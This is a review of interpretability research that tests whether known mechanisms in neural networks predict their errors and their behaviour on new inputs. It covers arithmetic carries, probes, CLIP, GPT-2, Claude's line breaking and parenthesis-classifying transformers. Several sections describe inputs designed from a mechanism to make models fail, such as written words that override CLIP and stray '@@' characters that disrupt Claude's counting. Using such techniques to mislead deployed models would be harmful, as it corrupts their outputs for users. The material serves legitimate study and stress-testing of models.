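Adding more numbers makes the carry harder to anticipate because it can be larger. With four numbers, the units can pass on a carry of up to 3, so the next carry is uncertain whenever the tens add up to a total ending in 7, 8 or 9. For k numbers with random digits, where k is at most 10, the share of uncertain columns is (k − 1)/10. A model that looks one column ahead and otherwise flips a coin should therefore have an accuracy of

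$$1-\frac{k-1}{20}$$

on the first digit. Here are the predictions and the measured accuracies when the prompt contained no solved example:

| Numbers added | Baeumel and colleagues' prediction | Prediction for random digits | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 94.6% | 97.1% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 90% | 87.8% | 85.1% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 79.2% | 83.4% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 80% | 72.3% | 80.4% |
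| 8 | 66.4% | 65% | 43.6% | 15.8% |
| 11 | 54.0% | 55% | 5.4% | 12.2% |

The predictions are roughly right for sums of up to five numbers and far too high for sums of eight or more. Baeumel and colleagues regard the rule as an upper limit and suspect that the models saw few sums that long in training. But with one solved example in the prompt, Gemma's accuracy on sums of four numbers was 90.7%, which is above the prediction.

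A model with one column of lookahead can do better than a coin flip. When the tens digits of four numbers total 27, the carry into the hundreds rises from 2 to 3 only if the units digits total at least 30. With random digits this happens about 2% of the time, so always assuming the smaller carry would be right in about 98% of these cases. The researchers had also measured the overall decline before they proposed the rule, and almost any account implies that longer sums are harder. The five sets of two-number problems are stronger evidence.

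### A noisy carry instead of a missing one

Wen and colleagues offer an account in which the model uses all the columns to the right, but imprecisely. They define the carry potential of a position as

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10}+\frac{r_2}{100}+\frac{r_3}{1000}+\cdots$$

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, Φ is 0.9 + 0.12, or 1.02, so the carry is 1. If the model's estimate of Φ contains random noise with standard deviation σ, it will sometimes fall below 1 and the model will miss the carry. The probability of an error is

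$$Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)+Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where δ is the fractional part of Φ and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z.

The researchers tested Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Its errors clustered where Φ was close to a whole number, and the formula fit their distribution with an R² of 0.80 when σ was about 0.05. Because the researchers chose σ to fit those same errors, the formula describes the errors more than it predicts them.

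When the tens digits in a two-number sum add up to 9, the one-digit rule gives the same chance of an error whatever the units are. With σ at 0.05, the noise account instead gives an error rate of 34% if the units sum to 12 and 5% if they sum to 18. Averaged over random units, it implies that the model gets the first digit right in 69% of the cases that need a carry and 76% of those that don't. Mistral got 77% and 71%. The rough agreement could be a coincidence, because the noise level comes from a different model and a longer task. Sorting Mistral's errors by the sum of the units would directly test the noise account.

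Wen and colleagues tested a prediction about interventions. If the model stores the carry as a position along a line, a small push should change the digit when Φ is near a boundary, and a larger push should be needed elsewhere. Pushes of about 0.1 to 0.3 were enough near a boundary, while stable cases needed about 0.5, though the researchers report this for only one group of activations. They also tried correcting the model's digits using probes for the column sum and the carry. Replacing the probe's reading of the carry with the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while using the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%, which suggests that the carry is the main source of error.

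The account does not extend to multiplication. *Close enough?* applied the same formula to Qwen3.5-2B's answers to all 8,100 products of two-digit numbers, and it fit worse than a constant error rate. In a larger set of products, 92.7% of the model's wrong tens digits had the same parity as the correct digit, compared with about 44% expected by chance. Small Llama and Gemma models did not show this pattern.

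### Long sums in frontier models

For *AI-rithmetic*, researchers at Google looked for carry errors in much larger models. They gave each model 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. As the numbers got longer, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. That version still made mistakes when it didn't run code or copied the result incorrectly.

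The researchers counted an error as a "close carry" if the first wrong digit was one too low and the column to its right summed to 10, or one too high and that column summed to 9. These sums include any incoming carry. For example, answering 302 instead of 402 to 147 + 255 is a close carry error. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close carries. Close carries were also far more common than other carrying errors in the models tested, so the error-prone columns are much the same as in Mistral and Gemma.

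Most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes had a different cause. These models misaligned the two numbers, adding them as if one had shifted sideways. For 555,555 + 123,456, shifting the first number by one place gives 5,679,006 instead of 679,011. Neither the one-digit rule nor the noise account implies this error, but knowing how a model divides numbers into tokens helps explain it. GPT-5's tokenizer splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, which leaves one or two digits at the end unless the length is a multiple of three. GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate at those lengths. When Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o misaligned two numbers, they most often shifted one by three places. The Gemini models, which seem to use one token per digit, most often shifted one by a single place.

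Close carries can also be used to predict how accuracy falls with length. If a model makes an error at each one independently with probability p, and makes no other kind of error, it gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About 20% of columns in a random sum are close carries, so a model with p = 1% would get about 82% of 100-digit sums right. The researchers checked this on sums with exactly 15 close carries by counting how many of those carries each model got right before its first carry error. The counts often closely matched what independent errors would produce, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several models were less likely to fail at the last close carry than independence implies.

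Newer models make far fewer mistakes. *Sketchpad* (2026) describes a preregistered comparison on 220 problems, including sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with up to 20 digits. A small model designed to calculate one column at a time got all 220 right, and the best of ten other models got 217. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered 98.5% of four-digit multiplications correctly even without written reasoning. Inserting the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler before the answer raised this to 100%.

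Long carries are no longer always the hardest cases. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), three versions of a model got 96.8% to 100% of sums right when a carry passed through every column, but only 65.6% to 73.8% when the digits suggested a long carry that did not occur. These results combine answer-only prompts with prompts that allowed written working. The one-digit rule would have predicted many errors on the long carries.

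### Detecting errors with a probe

Many arithmetic errors can be detected without knowing what causes them. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained probes on Gemma 2 2B's activations at the equals sign of three-digit sums. One method used two probes, one for the digit the model was about to write and one for the correct digit, and flagged an error if they disagreed. A second method trained a single probe to classify the answer as right or wrong. Most versions were over 90% accurate on a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

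The probes also worked on new kinds of text. Without further training, they were about 85% accurate on addition steps in word problems, where the model had to write each step as an equation. For reasoning in ordinary prose, Sun and colleagues used probes trained on a wider range of numbers. The best of these was 72% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

In normal use, such a probe would raise many false alarms because the model is usually right. Gemma 2 2B got 3,329 of 319,972 sums (1.04%) wrong. If a probe correctly classified 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones, only about one in six of its warnings would be correct.

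A probe also needs activations from the problem itself, so it can flag a mistake only after the model has started on that problem. The one-digit rule identifies 147 + 255 as risky for Mistral before the model is run on it, and predicts 3 as the likely wrong first digit. A probe for correctness doesn't explain why an error occurs or show how to construct more problems that cause it.

The rule may poorly predict the digits after the first in a wrong answer. Of Gemma 2 2B's 3,329 wrong answers, all but one had the wrong hundreds digit, as expected if the errors come from deciding the first digit too early. But about two thirds also had the wrong tens digit, so at most about a third could be answers like 302, where only the first digit is wrong.

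### Why a model can miss an error it has the answer to

A model that can add correctly may still accept someone else's wrong sum. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied this in four small language models in *The Validation Gap*. They used word problems with a written solution, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and changed one of the two 13s to a wrong number. The models then had to judge whether each solution was valid. Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged both the correct and the altered version correctly for about 60% of problems, and the other three did so for 86% to 99%.

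The researchers found that the models rely on attention heads in the lower and middle layers that compare the two written numbers. These consistency heads attend strongly from one number to the other when the digits match. The models should therefore miss an error that appears in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples".

All four models had great difficulty with such errors, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to 12.4%, much lower than its earlier score would have suggested. The inputs were not completely new, since the researchers had also recorded the heads' attention on solutions with matching errors. But the mechanism correctly predicted which solutions would fool the models and that the models would wrongly judge them "valid". Replacing the activations of six consistency heads with those from a solution with a single error changed that verdict in many cases.

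The models failed even though all four could complete the sum correctly every time. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a probe could read the correct sum only in the higher layers, after the consistency heads had compared the written numbers. Bertolazzi and colleagues reasoned that the check would improve if this information arrived earlier. They copied the activations from layer 22 at the first digit of the written sum and added them to layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on matching errors rose by about 81 percentage points, with no marked drop on solutions where only the written sum was wrong.

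## Inputs designed from a known mechanism to make a model fail (2019 to 2025)

Researchers knew which comparison the models made, so they fooled them with word problem solutions that would pass it, each with the same wrong number in two places. A designed failure is a strong test of a mechanism, as is any prediction of a particular error, because a model's usual accuracy gives no reason to expect the error.

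Making a network fail is, by itself, weak evidence that its mechanism is understood. Nearly every network fails on some inputs, and an automatic search can often find them without anyone understanding the network. A more useful test compares the designed inputs with similar ones that people choose without knowing the mechanism.

### Image patches suggested by an activation atlas

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) studied InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. An activation atlas is a map of what one layer of the network responds to. To make one, they ran a million training images through the network and recorded the layer's activations at one random place in each image. They arranged the activations in two dimensions with similar ones close together, divided the map into cells, and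 averaged the activations in each cell. For each average, they generated a picture that would produce it and estimated which categories it favors.

An atlas can show that a network uses one detector for two unrelated things. When the researchers compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", they found a detector associated with the shark that seemed to respond both to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. So they pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale. A small baseball changed the network's answer to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". Someone who knew only what was in the picture might have predicted the "baseball" error, but probably not the "great white shark" one.

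A detector for steam locomotives seemed to help the network recognize scuba divers by their metal air tanks, which suggested that a patch showing a locomotive could turn "snorkel" into "scuba diver". A patch of noodles, meant to turn "frying pan" into "wok", had a weaker effect. This fits the atlas, where noodles favored "wok" over "frying pan" less strongly, but the researchers offered this explanation after seeing the result.

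Carter and colleagues tested ten sample patches on 1,000 training images of the relevant category. The patches produced the intended wrong answer for about 40% of images, or about half when the researchers could pick the best corner and size. They compared each patch with a patch of random noise to check that it wasn't just covering up the original object. This comparison doesn't test whether the choice of picture mattered. A study could test that more directly by using photographs of other objects, chosen without the atlas, and counting how often they change the model's answer from whale to shark.

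Many pairs of categories suggested no patch, and some pictures in the atlas had no effect when pasted, so the 40% also isn't the success rate of atlas predictions in general. Patches optimized by computer to fool a network work far more reliably, and making them requires no understanding of the network.

### Written words that override objects

CLIP, an OpenAI image model trained on images paired with text from the internet, learned to read some of the writing in images. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. One responds to spiders, the word "spider" and Spider-Man. Another, called the finance neuron, responds to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. If CLIP recognizes piggy banks partly through this neuron, then adding dollar signs to a photograph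 of a dog should make CLIP label it "piggy bank", and it did.

To measure how often such errors occur, the researchers printed a word or symbol in eight fixed places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The text changed about 7% to 8% of the pixels. They counted a success when the intended category became the top answer, and excluded images that already had that answer. Four of their nine attacks gave these results:

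| Added text | Intended wrong answer | How the researchers found the text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | Examining neurons | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | Searching category names | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | Examining neurons | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | Examining neurons | 36.4% |

Without added text, the classifier classified 74.2% of images correctly. If its errors were spread evenly across the other 999 categories, it would give any particular wrong answer about 0.03% of the time. Even the least successful of these attacks produced the intended wrong answer more than a thousand times as often.

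The search through category names serves as a comparison because it didn't use the neurons. It supplied six of the nine attacks, and "shark" worked better than two of the three attacks that came from neurons. Anyone who knew that CLIP can read could have tried this search. Examining neurons was more useful for finding text that isn't a category name, such as the dollar signs. Goh and colleagues looked for neurons that seemed sensitive to text and reported the attacks that worked, so the success rates don't indicate how often a promising neuron leads to a successful attack.

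The broader prediction that writing would override objects came before these tests. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, proposed the attacks after the team discovered that the model was using text to classify images. *SCAM* (2025) found that newer vision-language models are still susceptible to these attacks, and that digitally added text misleads them as effectively as real writing in a photograph.

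*Dyslexify* later traced more of the mechanism, finding that some attention heads in the second half of CLIP's layers carry information about written text to the output. Ablating these heads improved performance on images with misleading text by up to 22%, as expected if they cause the errors.

### Sentences that repeat both names

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, reverse-engineered how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary", the indirect object. A simple procedure is to find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that remains. The researchers found 26 attention heads that together do roughly this. The main steps are:

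| Position in the sentence | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | Duplicate-token heads | Attend to the first "John" and record where it is |
| Second "John" | Induction heads | Attend to the word after the first "John" and record similar information |
| Final "to" | S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Attend to the second "John" and pass this information on |
| Final "to" | Name-mover heads | Attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and raise the logit of the name they attend to |

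The S-inhibition heads pass on both the position of the first "John" and the name itself. By replacing their output with output from other sentences, the researchers could reverse either signal separately. The lead of the right name's logit over the wrong one's was approximately

$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,n$$

where p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the other name's position, and n is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured lead was −3.16, so the model favored "John". The position matters more than twice as much as the name.

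On ordinary sentences of this kind, the model ranked "Mary" above "John" 99.3% of the time. When the researchers ablated the attention heads outside this group of 26 and left the MLPs alone, "Mary" kept 87% of its lead. When they ablated the three name-mover heads, the lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Someone who knew only the main steps would have wrongly predicted that this second ablation would make the model fail.

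Because the model relied on repetition to tell the names apart, the researchers could try to make it fail by changing its input instead of editing its activations. They inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day" between "John and Mary went to the store" and "John gave a bottle of milk to". Both names then appeared twice, so repetition no longer distinguished them. For comparison, they inserted the same sentence about John.

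| Sentences | Average lead of "Mary" over "John" | "John" outranks "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about John | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The comparison rules out added length as the cause, since an extra sentence about John slightly improved the model's performance. It doesn't show that finding the failure required knowing the circuit. A person who guessed that GPT-2 favors the less frequent name would have predicted the same changes, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people could have found these sentences without the circuit, given enough effort.

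The account also predicted the increase in errors better than it predicted their frequency. If the model discarded every repeated name, it would have no name left to output. Choosing between the two at random would then make it wrong half the time, about twice as often as it was. The researchers noticed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", a pattern absent from the sentences they had used to work out the circuit. They did not determine what else made the model still favor "Mary".

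### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides to break a line

Some text, such as old emails and source code, has a fixed line width. To continue it correctly, a language model has to predict a newline whenever the next word won't fit. This is hard because the model receives tokens of different lengths, and nothing in its input gives the number of characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026; first published online in October 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it.

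In one example, lines can have up to 50 characters, and the text ends with the 42-character line "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word is "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 characters with the space before it, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits on the same line because it adds only four characters with its space.

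The model first estimates how many characters are in the current line so far. At the start of a line, several heads in the first layer attend to the last newline, then gradually shift their attention to the tokens after it. The size of this shift gives a rough token count, which each head converts to characters using an average token length of about four, then adjusts if the tokens are unusually long or short. The heads make this shift at different distances from the newline, so their combined output is more precise than any one head's. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and adding heads from the second layer raises this to 0.97.

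The model represents the count as a position along a twisting curve that lies mostly in six dimensions. The curve keeps 150 different counts far enough apart, whereas a straight line would have to be very long to do so. It also lets the model compare two counts by rotating one onto the other.

It uses this to detect the end of a line. At each newline, the model stores the length of the line that just ended, on a similar curve. Heads that the researchers call boundary heads then compare the current count i with the stored width k. If c_i and w_k are the vectors for these two numbers, the relevant part of the attention score is

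$$c_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,w_k$$

The matrices rotate the curves so that this score is highest when k is slightly larger than i. A boundary head therefore attends strongly to the previous newline when the current line is almost full. One of these heads responds similarly when 5 or 17 characters remain, but others peak at different distances, so together they distinguish the two cases. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that the model would need more of them.

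Finally, the model compares the space left on the line with the length of the word it is about to write. Near the output, it represents these two quantities in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. A classifier based on this arrangement ranked a place that needed a newline above one that didn't 91% of the time. Some of the classifier's errors come from the model's wrong predictions of the next word.

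Interventions support the account. Ablating the dimensions that hold the count greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a newline but had little effect otherwise. In the aluminum example, replacing the activations for 42 characters with the average activations for other counts changed whether the model broke the line.

### Characters that disturb the count

For every line width the researchers tried, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line. Its accuracy on ordinary prose gave no reason to expect that two stray characters would affect its predictions.

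The count depends on heads attending to the previous newline. Gurnee and colleagues found that in git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file, these heads sometimes attend to the marker "@@" instead. This makes sense in a diff, since the text after the marker may need its own count. In ordinary prose, attending to the marker should disrupt the count.

The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line length. The heads split their attention between the newline and the "@@", as predicted, and the model no longer predicted the newline properly. The researchers had seen the heads respond to "@@" only in code, so the prediction covered a new kind of input, although they did not preregister it.

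They then inserted 180 different pairs of characters in the same places. The original probability of a newline was 0.79. Most pairs changed it moderately and left the newline as the top prediction. Pairs of identical characters were no more disruptive than other pairs. The pairs that disrupted the prediction substantially were "@@", ">>", "}}", ";|", "||", two backquotes, and a backquote followed by a comma. Most of these have some connection with code or with separating text.

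This comparison is better than those in the earlier studies because it shows how often an arbitrary pair works. Seven of 180 is about 4%, so choosing pairs at random would usually have failed. Trying symbols from programming would have worked more often. The researchers also did not predict the other six pairs in advance. Across the pairs, the effect on the newline prediction correlated with how much attention the heads paid to the inserted characters. This supports the proposed cause, but using the correlation to forecast an error requires running the model on the new text and measuring its attention.

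In a second task, the researchers asked the model to compare the lengths of two lines. Inserting "@@" in one of them misled the model regardless of the order of the options. But if the text after the marker was longer than the other line, the model chose the other line as the shorter one. This result is expected if the model starts counting at the marker, but not if odd characters just confuse it in general.

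The account leaves out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines and how it handles words of more than one token, so it can't be used to calculate how much a given insertion will lower the probability of a newline.

It is also uncertain which other models make the same mistake. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) measured line breaking in several families of open models but did not test inserted characters. Gemma-2-9B predicted 77.9% of newlines correctly, while GPT-2 models predicted at most 19.7%, so "@@" has far fewer correct predictions to disrupt in GPT-2. In the models that T-Tech probed, the position in the line was easiest to read from the third layer or later, rather than from the first two layers as in Claude. To predict which characters will disrupt line breaking in one of these models, researchers would first need to find the heads that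 do its counting and check what else those heads attend to.

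## Systematic tests of prediction under distribution shift (2025 to 2026)

In 2025, two groups set out to measure how often knowing a mechanism helps predict behavior on new inputs, and whether a simpler signal would work just as well. The prediction that a stray "@@" would disrupt line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku can't answer either question, because it is a single prediction about one model. One group predicted whether a language model would answer altered questions correctly, and the other predicted which rule a small network would apply to unfamiliar strings. The groups disagree about whether a feature must cause a behavior to predict it.

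### Five tasks and one variable to look for

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They chose five tasks for which earlier research had proposed an intermediate variable, a quantity the model computes on the way to its answer. They then changed the questions in ways that shouldn't affect how to solve them.

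| Task | What the model has to do | Intermediate variable | Changes to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Give the name that appears only once in a sentence | Whether that name came first or second | Chinese names; new wording |
| Prices | Decide whether a price lies between two limits | Whether the price passes each limit | Another currency symbol; typos |
| Cities | Give a city's country | The country | Another language; unusual example cities |
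| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Choose an answer | The position of the chosen option | New option labels; a misleading extra option |
| Harry Potter | Obey an instruction to reveal nothing about the books | Whether to refuse | Longer passages; new wording |

The researchers located each variable using only familiar questions that the model had answered correctly. They reasoned that if the model still computes the variable as usual on a new question, its answer is probably right.

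The researchers deliberately picked changes that noticeably lowered the model's accuracy. With Chinese names, for example, it fell from 98% to 83%. They had therefore seen the model's overall accuracy on the new questions, though they didn't use those questions to locate the variables.

### Copying a variable into a solved problem

The names task uses the kind of sentence that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Small. If the new sentence is "Li Bai and Du Fu were working at the library. Du Fu decided to give a book to", the right answer is Li Bai, the first name. To check whether the model has computed this answer, the researchers take a familiar sentence that it has already completed correctly, such as "Anna and Mark were working at the office. Anna decided to give a pen to", where the answer is Mark, the second name.

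They run the model on both sentences and copy the position variable from the new sentence into the familiar one. If the model represents the new sentence's answer as "first", it should now complete the familiar sentence with "Anna", even though Anna is the one giving the pen.

The copying takes place at the second mention of the repeated name (here "Du Fu" and "Anna"). If r is the residual stream vector at that point, the researchers replace the familiar sentence's vector with

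$$r' = (I-Q^\top Q)\,r_{\text{familiar}} + Q^\top Q\,r_{\text{new}}$$

The rows of Q are 256 perpendicular directions that together hold the position variable. The first term is the familiar sentence's vector without the part that lies along those directions, and the second term is the part of the new sentence's vector that does lie along them. The researchers find Q by trying such swaps on 10,000 pairs of familiar sentences and adjusting the directions until the answers change as they should.

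Huang and colleagues call this method counterfactual simulation. They repeat the swap with several familiar sentences and score the new sentence by the share of swaps in which the model gives the expected name. If 19 out of 20 swaps work, the score is 0.95, and the model's answer to the new sentence is probably right. If only 11 work, the answer is suspect because the model has not represented the position firmly.

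Their second method, value probing, takes less computation because it needs no swaps. The researchers train a linear classifier on familiar sentences to read "first" or "second" from the same 256 directions. For a new sentence, the score is the higher of the classifier's two probabilities. A score of 0.98 suggests a right answer, and 0.55 suggests a wrong one.

Like the probes for arithmetic errors, both methods need activations from the new input.

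Counterfactual simulation also needs an expected position, which can come either from the new sentence or from the model's own answer to it. Researchers who take it from the sentence already know the right answer and could compare it directly with the model's. If they take it from the model's answer, the check will miss cases where the model firmly represents the wrong position and answers accordingly. The names task is therefore more useful for testing whether a mechanism carries over to new inputs than for finding errors in practice.

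### Results on ten shifts

The researchers evaluated each method by AUC-ROC, the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1. When the names were Chinese, counterfactual simulation scored 0.997. The best score based on output confidence, the probability that the model gave to its own answer, was 0.767.

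Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifts. It raised the average AUC-ROC over earlier methods by 13.84%, which appears to mean about 0.14 on this scale. Here are the results for six of the shifts:

| Shift | Output confidence (best version) | Probe on the last token of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
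| Prices in another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Cities, template in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Cities, unusual examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, new wording | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

The researchers trained the probe in the middle column to tell right answers from wrong ones. On familiar price questions it scored 0.955, better than counterfactual simulation's 0.907. Changing the currency symbol lowered the probe's score to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation's only to 0.856, so a comparison on familiar questions alone would have favored the method that did worse after the change.

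In the cities task, the researchers varied how unusual the examples in the prompt were. With two example cities from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence and counterfactual simulation scored about the same (0.933 and 0.932). With two from Suriname, the model was right 72% of the time, and the score for confidence fell to 0.739, while the score for counterfactual simulation was almost unchanged at 0.931.

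The results were weaker on MMLU, where confidence scored 0.810 on familiar questions and counterfactual simulation scored 0.785. Huang and colleagues think this is because the exam's subjects, which range from abstract algebra to international law, share only the multiple-choice format. The variable they located is the position of the chosen option. Knowing it is little help in predicting whether the choice is correct, because a model that does the algebra wrong and chooses option B can represent B as strongly as it would a right answer.

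AUC-ROC measures only how well a method ranks answers. Using the scores also requires a cutoff below which to distrust an answer, and a cutoff that works on familiar questions may be too high or too low after a distribution shift.

### The same methods on computer code

In November 2026, Campos, Klassert and Ulges applied both methods to a harder problem in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* They asked two language models whether a program was correct, then predicted whether each verdict was right. They used the verdict, "yes" or "no", as the variable to look for.

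For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the methods helped when the programming language changed between Python, C++ and Java. Value probing beat output confidence by 0.09 in AUC-ROC and the best method that didn't use the located variable by 0.04 on average. The methods had no consistent advantage for a second model, gpt-oss-20b. They also had none when the researchers trained on algorithm puzzles and tested on practical tasks that call software libraries, or the reverse. None of the methods reliably predicted whether a verdict was right after this change in task type.

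Value probing had been one of the weaker methods in Huang and colleagues' tests, but it did best on code. Campos and colleagues found that the gain came from knowing which directions to read, rather than from copying their contents into other problems.

As on MMLU, the mechanism is only partly known. The located variable represents the model's final "yes" or "no" about a program, but not how the model reached that answer. The gain of 0.04 is much smaller than the gains on names and prices, where the variable covers most of the task.

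### Predicting a network's rule from its attention

Li and colleagues studied their 270 small transformers, which had learned to classify strings of parentheses that fit both a counting rule and a nesting rule. They wanted to predict which rule each network would follow on strings where the rules give different answers, without running it on any of them.

One way to check nesting is to go through a string and keep track of how many more opening than closing parentheses there have been so far. If this number ever falls below zero, the string is badly nested. For example:

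| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opening minus closing so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The counts are equal at the end, so the counting rule accepts this string. The nesting rule rejects it because of position 3, which Li and colleagues call a violation.

They looked for attention heads that separate violations from other positions when the network reaches the end of a string. A head qualified if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. Most of these heads were either violation-detecting heads, which always attend more to violations, or sign-matching heads, which attend to violations if the string's last position is a violation and to the other positions if it isn't. In the string above, a violation-detecting head would favor position 3, while a sign-matching head would favor positions 1, 2 and 4.

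Networks with a head that distinguishes violations on familiar strings, where counting would be enough, might be expected to apply the nesting rule to new strings, and they usually did. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the new strings, as the nesting rule requires. Of all the networks that rejected more than half, 68% had such a head. No one-layer network had such a head or learned the nesting rule.

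The 96% is less impressive than it looks because only 2% of the two-layer networks clearly leaned toward counting. Predicting "nesting" for any two-layer network was therefore fairly safe, even without examining it. Rejecting more than half of the strings is also a lenient standard. Only three of the 270 networks rejected every new string, so the predicted rule often gives the wrong answer for individual strings.

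Li and colleagues made a fairer comparison by fitting their predictors on 150 networks and testing them on the other 120. They included a baseline that used only each network's configuration (number of layers, heads per layer and weight decay strength).

| Information used | AUC-ROC on randomly chosen new networks | AUC-ROC on networks with an unfamiliar combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
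| Heads that separate violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For networks like those already studied, examining a network's internals was less useful for forecasting its behavior than knowing its training settings. Examining the internals was worthwhile only when the settings were unfamiliar. Even then, forecasts didn't require understanding what the attention heads were doing, because general statistics, such as the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the end of the string, predicted behavior slightly better than the heads that the researchers could interpret.

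### A second population that forms questions

The revised version of the study adds 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. In "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb, "does", to the front. A network that instead moves the first auxiliary would begin the question with "Doesn't". The main auxiliary came first in every training sentence, so both rules gave the correct question.

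Li and colleagues searched the first three layers of each network for an attention head that gives more than 20% of its attention to the main auxiliary on at least 80% of familiar sentences. They found such a head in 59 networks, and 76% of those networks mostly applied the right rule to new sentences. Among all the networks that mostly applied the right rule, 85% had such a head.

Those figures imply that about 53 of the 79 networks, or 67%, followed the right rule. Predicting that every network follows it would be correct 67% of the time, and using the heads raises the accuracy to about 72%. The small gain is understandable because the main auxiliary is also the first one in every familiar sentence, so a head that finds the first auxiliary would pass the test as easily as one that uses the sentence's structure.

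### Heads that work against the rule they predict

If violation-detecting heads carry out the nesting rule, disabling them should make a network worse at rejecting badly nested strings. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing attention to spread evenly over the string. Networks with violation-detecting heads got worse, but networks with sign-matching heads got better. Having a sign-matching head therefore predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule, even though the head itself interfered with nesting. Disabling one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

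A predictor can work this way if it shares a cause with the behavior. A head can favor or avoid violations only if an earlier part of the network has already computed where they are. The network needs the same information to apply the nesting rule. A sign-matching head may therefore show that the network has this information without being the part that uses it properly. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads could be side effects of learning to nest, or that they malfunction on new strings.

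However, this result applies to heads that the researchers classified by their behavior on the *new* strings. A forecast can use only familiar strings, and when the researchers classified heads by their behavior on those, disabling either type tended to make nesting worse. The two classifications differ because 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favored violations on the new ones. The heads used in the actual forecasts therefore helped the nesting rule more, on average, than the result for the new-string classification suggests.

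The switching heads make it hard to extend a mechanism to new inputs. Ablations on familiar strings don't solve this problem, because their effects correlate only weakly with the effects of ablations on new strings.

In the networks that form questions, disabling the predictive heads changed performance on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average and left accuracy on familiar sentences unchanged.

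### Does a predictive feature have to cause the behavior?

Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses can reliably predict its behavior. Other features may correlate with correct answers on familiar questions for reasons that no longer hold after a shift, as seems to have happened with the probe whose score dropped from 0.955 to 0.627.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusals to make a related argument. If some activations predict that a model will refuse a harmful request, an earlier layer might cause both the activations and the refusal. A researcher who doesn't know whether it does can't say when the correlation should fail. Changing the activations and seeing the model refuse is stronger evidence that they cause refusal. But Joshi and colleagues stress that this result holds only for the conditions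 tested, and doesn't establish that the same change would work against a new kind of jailbreak.

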